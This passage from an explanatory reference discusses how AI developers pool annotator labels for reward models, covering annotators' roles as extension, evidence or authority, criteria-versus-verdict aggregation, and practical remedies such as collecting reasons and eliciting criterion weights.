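A developer can avoid most of this puzzle because annotators supply labels and the developer acts on them, like a single trustee who consults several advisers. But the developer has to ask where the advisers' estimates came from. Suppose both advisers started with the same probability for each event, then received independent evidence. If they started at 50%, Bayes' rule gives each event a probability of 50% and the project a 25% chance of success, as in the example. If they started at 80%, it gives each event only 20% and the project a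 4% chance, so the advisers' unanimous verdict was right.

Nehring assumes full discussion, which rules out differences in private information. Annotators who label separately don't have that discussion, so a reversal in their labels could come from unshared evidence or from disagreement that would remain after discussion.

### Extension, evidence and authority

To apply any of this to a reward model, a developer has to know what role the annotators play. Coyne distinguishes three. In the *extension* role, annotators judge as the developer would, in cases the developer has no time to consider. In the *evidence* role, they help the developer learn the facts or what a community believes or prefers. In the *authority* role, they have some standing to decide how the model should behave, whether or not there is a correct answer.

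The connection between these roles and Nehring's distinction is this reference's own. Extension and evidence are both forms of shared responsibility, since in neither role do the annotators' own wishes carry weight as wishes. Authority is closer to shared self-interest, but the match is imperfect. The table shows what follows for pooling:

| Role | What to pool | Does a unanimous verdict bind? | What agreement scores show |
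|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | Criteria, using the developer's rubric | No, but it may expose a faulty rubric | Whether annotators apply the instructions alike |
| Evidence about facts | Criteria, if the evidence on each is independent | No | Reliability, if annotators judge independently |
| Evidence about public preferences | Verdicts, kept as proportions | No, but it is direct evidence of a shared preference | How far people agree |
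| Authority | Verdicts, using a fair procedure | Yes, within the limits of the authority | How far the panel agrees |

Coyne places InstructGPT in the extension category because its researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences. They used 75% agreement with their own labels as a soft cut-off when choosing annotators. A developer in this position can overrule even a unanimous panel. But if annotators who understand the developer's aims all fail a response that the rubric passes, the rubric may not describe what the developer wants. Comparing annotators' labels with the developer's is more useful than comparing them with each other, since the annotators could all misread an instruction in the same way.

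*Premise-Based versus Outcome-Based Information Aggregation* (de Clippel and Eliaz, 2013) supports pooling judgments on each criterion when those judgments are evidence about facts. In its model, voters want the same thing, receive noisy signals about each criterion, and vote strategically. Whatever such a group can achieve by voting on the verdict, it can also achieve by voting on the criteria, because members can copy a vote on the verdict by marking the criteria in one pattern that passes or another that fails. Sometimes the group can do better by voting on the criteria.

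That proof doesn't describe ordinary annotators, because it would require them to coordinate on false labels. When people report their opinions honestly, either method can be more accurate, depending on how reliable the judgments are. *Optimal Truth-Tracking Rules for the Aggregation of Incomplete Judgments* reports that earlier comparisons found voting on criteria superior most of the time. Hartmann and Sprenger (2012) favour a procedure based on reasons when the group needs to judge every proposition correctly as well as reach the right decision. A developer who trains a separate score for each criterion has the same need. De Clippel and Eliaz also show that the advantage usually becomes marginal when many people vote, but most labelling panels have only three to five members.

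If the developer wants to know which response the public prefers, the overall verdict is the right thing to measure. The verdict doesn't follow from the criteria in the way Nehring's argument requires, because people may care about something the rubric leaves out. Low agreement on the verdict is then evidence that the public is divided.

Coyne compares these annotators to a "mini-legislature". He thinks they need to be a random or representative sample of the public, and that the developer probably has to consent to their authority. Their verdict then gives the developer a reason to act, even if it isn't evidence that something is true. But legislators also make decisions for other people, so the liberal defence doesn't fully apply to them. The annotators' unanimous verdict binds the developer because of their authority, but that authority has limits. A panel with authority over what counts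 as "harmful" must still interpret the word reasonably.

A representative panel could also have authority over the rubric instead of over individual responses. Coyne describes Collective Constitutional AI, a method in which a representative group chooses the principles and a model applies them. If members later object to what their principles imply for some response, both the principles and the objection carry the panel's authority, so it would be sensible for the developer to decide in advance which prevails.

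The roles can also conflict within one project. Coyne argues that extension and authority are incompatible, because a developer who removes annotators for disagreeing with the developer destroys the independence that their authority requires. Evidence and authority can coexist. A jury's verdict, for example, carries weight both because jurors are good at finding the truth and because of how the court chose them.

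### Annotators are seldom the users

Shared self-interest requires that the people who label the responses be the same people who live with the results, which is rare. Conitzer and colleagues distinguish the people an AI system affects from those who give feedback, and list crowdwork platforms such as Mechanical Turk and Upwork among the usual sources of annotators. They suggest borrowing methods for selecting citizens' assemblies, and note that some affected people, such as small children, would need a representative.

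Some annotators are clearly trustees. In *DistressBench* (2026), a benchmark for how models support people in crisis, three clinicians mark each criterion as met or not met, and the majority decides. All three agreed on 75% of 2,908 judgments. The clinicians won't receive the support they are grading, so they have no personal stake that a unanimous verdict would protect. If they unanimously failed a response overall that passed under the majority labels, the developer should treat this as a reason to look for a missing criterion or a dependence between criteria.

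Asking the public doesn't necessarily give it authority either. OpenAI treated the public as advisers when it collected views on its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. It adopted some changes, deferred others and set some aside on grounds of principle or feasibility. This is fine if the developer is open about it. Coyne worries about developers who advertise annotators' independence while keeping control themselves, which makes the developers seem less responsible for harm.

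Nehring leaves open what to do in mixed cases, where people have both a responsibility and a personal interest. A parent who labels advice about fevers might one day use it, but so might many other parents who had no say. The labeling parent's personal interest makes their judgment more relevant, but it doesn't give them a right to make mistakes for everyone else. The case for deference is much stronger if, say, three flatmates are setting the rules for an assistant that only they will use.

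### Splitting annotation into dimensions

Coyne recommends dividing annotation into separable dimensions and giving each its own procedure. People with relevant knowledge would judge factual accuracy, people who can report a community's standards would judge offensiveness, and tone would be left mainly to the developer. A representative panel would have the authority to decide whether a model should take a stance on a political controversy.

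Labeling each aspect of a response separately lets a developer see which one caused the response to fail, and use agreement scores for accuracy without also using them to filter out unpopular political views. It also avoids asking one annotator to imitate the developer, report the facts and represent the public all at once. Coyne cites some empirical evidence that separate labels work better than overall ones.

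But the recommendation conflicts with the earlier results on separate panels, which will overturn some unanimous verdicts. For example, in *AURA-Eval* (2026), a framework for testing how AI agents act under risk, annotators labelled only one assigned dimension of each sample, such as the type of action or its safety. They were unanimous on 165 of the 243 samples that received final labels, but labels for single dimensions can't show whether anyone would have rejected the combined result.

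How serious this objection is depends on the annotators' role. If pharmacists judge whether a dose is correct and a public panel judges whether the tone is acceptable, it hardly matters if the developer overrules some pharmacists who dislike the tone, because it never wanted their opinion on tone. The objection is much stronger if the public panel has authority over the response as a whole, since the developer would then be overruling the people who were supposed to decide.

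Consulting the panels in sequence can help. In the piano example, combining the psychologists' beliefs with the parents' values contradicted the verdict that both panels shared. If the developer had shown the parents the psychologists' estimate before asking for their verdict, parents who accepted the estimate would have agreed with the pooled result. If they didn't accept it, the developer would at least have learned that their verdict rested on a different view of the facts.

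Splitting also leaves the weights between dimensions undecided. Coyne acknowledges this but replies that any single reward already contains such weights. He suggests applying the same framework to them, so a developer could set the weights as a matter of extension, estimate them from public preferences, or ask a representative panel to decide. A panel seems best where the dimensions involve contested values, but it can weigh them sensibly only if it sees whole responses. Its members may therefore have to make the combined judgment that splitting was meant to avoid.

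### What developers can do

Four practical responses address different parts of the problem:

| Response | Main cost | Conflict it addresses | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for reasons | Time to write and read explanations | Reveals spurious unanimity | Whether to act on it |
| Share reasons before final labels | Extra rounds, and loss of independence | Private information and factual mistakes | Differences in values |
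| Collect verdicts beside criteria | One more question per item | Reveals reversals | Which side should give way |
| Elicit weights | More questions, often hard ones | Agreement on criteria that leaves the ranking open | Whose weights to use |

**Asking for reasons** can take seconds, or it can require paying for writing and checking. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) had annotators tick one of five reasons for each preference, such as "more accurate" or "less harmful". This is quick, but both annotators in the piano case could tick "more helpful", which would hide their conflict. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025) required two or three sentences about each choice, grounded in the text. The researchers flagged readers whose explanations contradicted their choices and excluded those who used AI to write their explanations.

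Annotators' written reasons can show why agreement on a criterion doesn't settle the overall verdict. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), seven annotators compared pairs of stories. On one pair, all seven chose the same story for empathy but split 5–2 on which was better overall. But to find spurious unanimity, a developer would have to ask for reasons on pairs where the verdicts agree, which usually get the least attention. A sample of those pairs would be enough to show whether the problem is common.

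Sharing reasons can correct factual mistakes. *Cicero* (2018) describes a system in which crowdworkers discuss each other's justifications. Individual accuracy rose from 66.7% to 98.8% on a version of the word game Codenames, where the questions had objective answers that workers could agree on. If the piano annotators came to agree only on the facts, measured agreement would fall even though their labels had become more informative.

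People can also give way to arguments that are merely persuasive. *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025) found that reading a model's arguments for or against an answer changed how plausible people thought it was. A developer should record each person's label before showing them anyone else's reasons, then keep both the first and revised labels. The first labels preserve the independent evidence, and comparing them with the revised ones shows which agreements remain after discussion. If people who are deciding for themselves still agree after hearing each other's reasons, the case for deferring to them is stronger, because their situation is closer to the full discussion Nehring assumes.

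Asking annotators for an overall verdict as well as a judgment on each criterion adds one question, which means a fifth more labels if there are five criteria. The developer can then flag every item on which the pooled criteria contradict a unanimous verdict. Conitzer and colleagues propose a more ambitious version, in which people rank responses and justify the ranking by how well each response satisfies principles from a fixed menu. A model learns to rate responses on each principle and to combine the ratings. The weights therefore depend on people's verdicts, but a single set of weights can still produce rankings that contradict the verdicts of annotators who weigh the principles differently.

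The meaning of a flag depends on the panel's role. If the panel provides factual evidence, a flag is a reason to check whether the criteria are complete and independent. If its role is extension, the developer can decide the case and correct the rubric. If it has authority, its verdict should stand unless the panel has exceeded its remit.

**Eliciting weights** helps when everyone agrees on how a response does on each criterion but not on which criteria matter most. In *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), about 1,000 people from 19 countries ranked four responses to each prompt, then rated six criteria from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this) and could add their own. Scores built from the pooled ratings matched the crowd's average ranking on 61% of pairs. A shorter version, with at most four compatible criteria per prompt, matched it on 58%. In a follow-up with new responses, the figures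 were 75% and 76%, though Hitzig and colleagues caution that the two sets of responses aren't easy to compare. The crowd's ranking averages over people who disagreed, so the mismatches aren't reversals of unanimous verdicts.

The full version weights each criterion by its average rating multiplied by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it. A criterion that 16 people rated 5 on average counts as much as one that a single person wrote and rated 10. If half the participants rate a criterion 10 and the other half −10, its weight is zero, the same as if nobody cared about it. The shorter version removes conflicting criteria, which makes a high score achievable but tends to favour the dominant views.

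Hitzig and colleagues warn that ready-made criteria may anchor people's answers, and that any single score builds in a particular compromise. They recommend reporting results under different weights or for different groups when preferences are split. A developer could also ask about concrete trade-offs instead of collecting ratings, as Baucells and Sarin suggest for committees.
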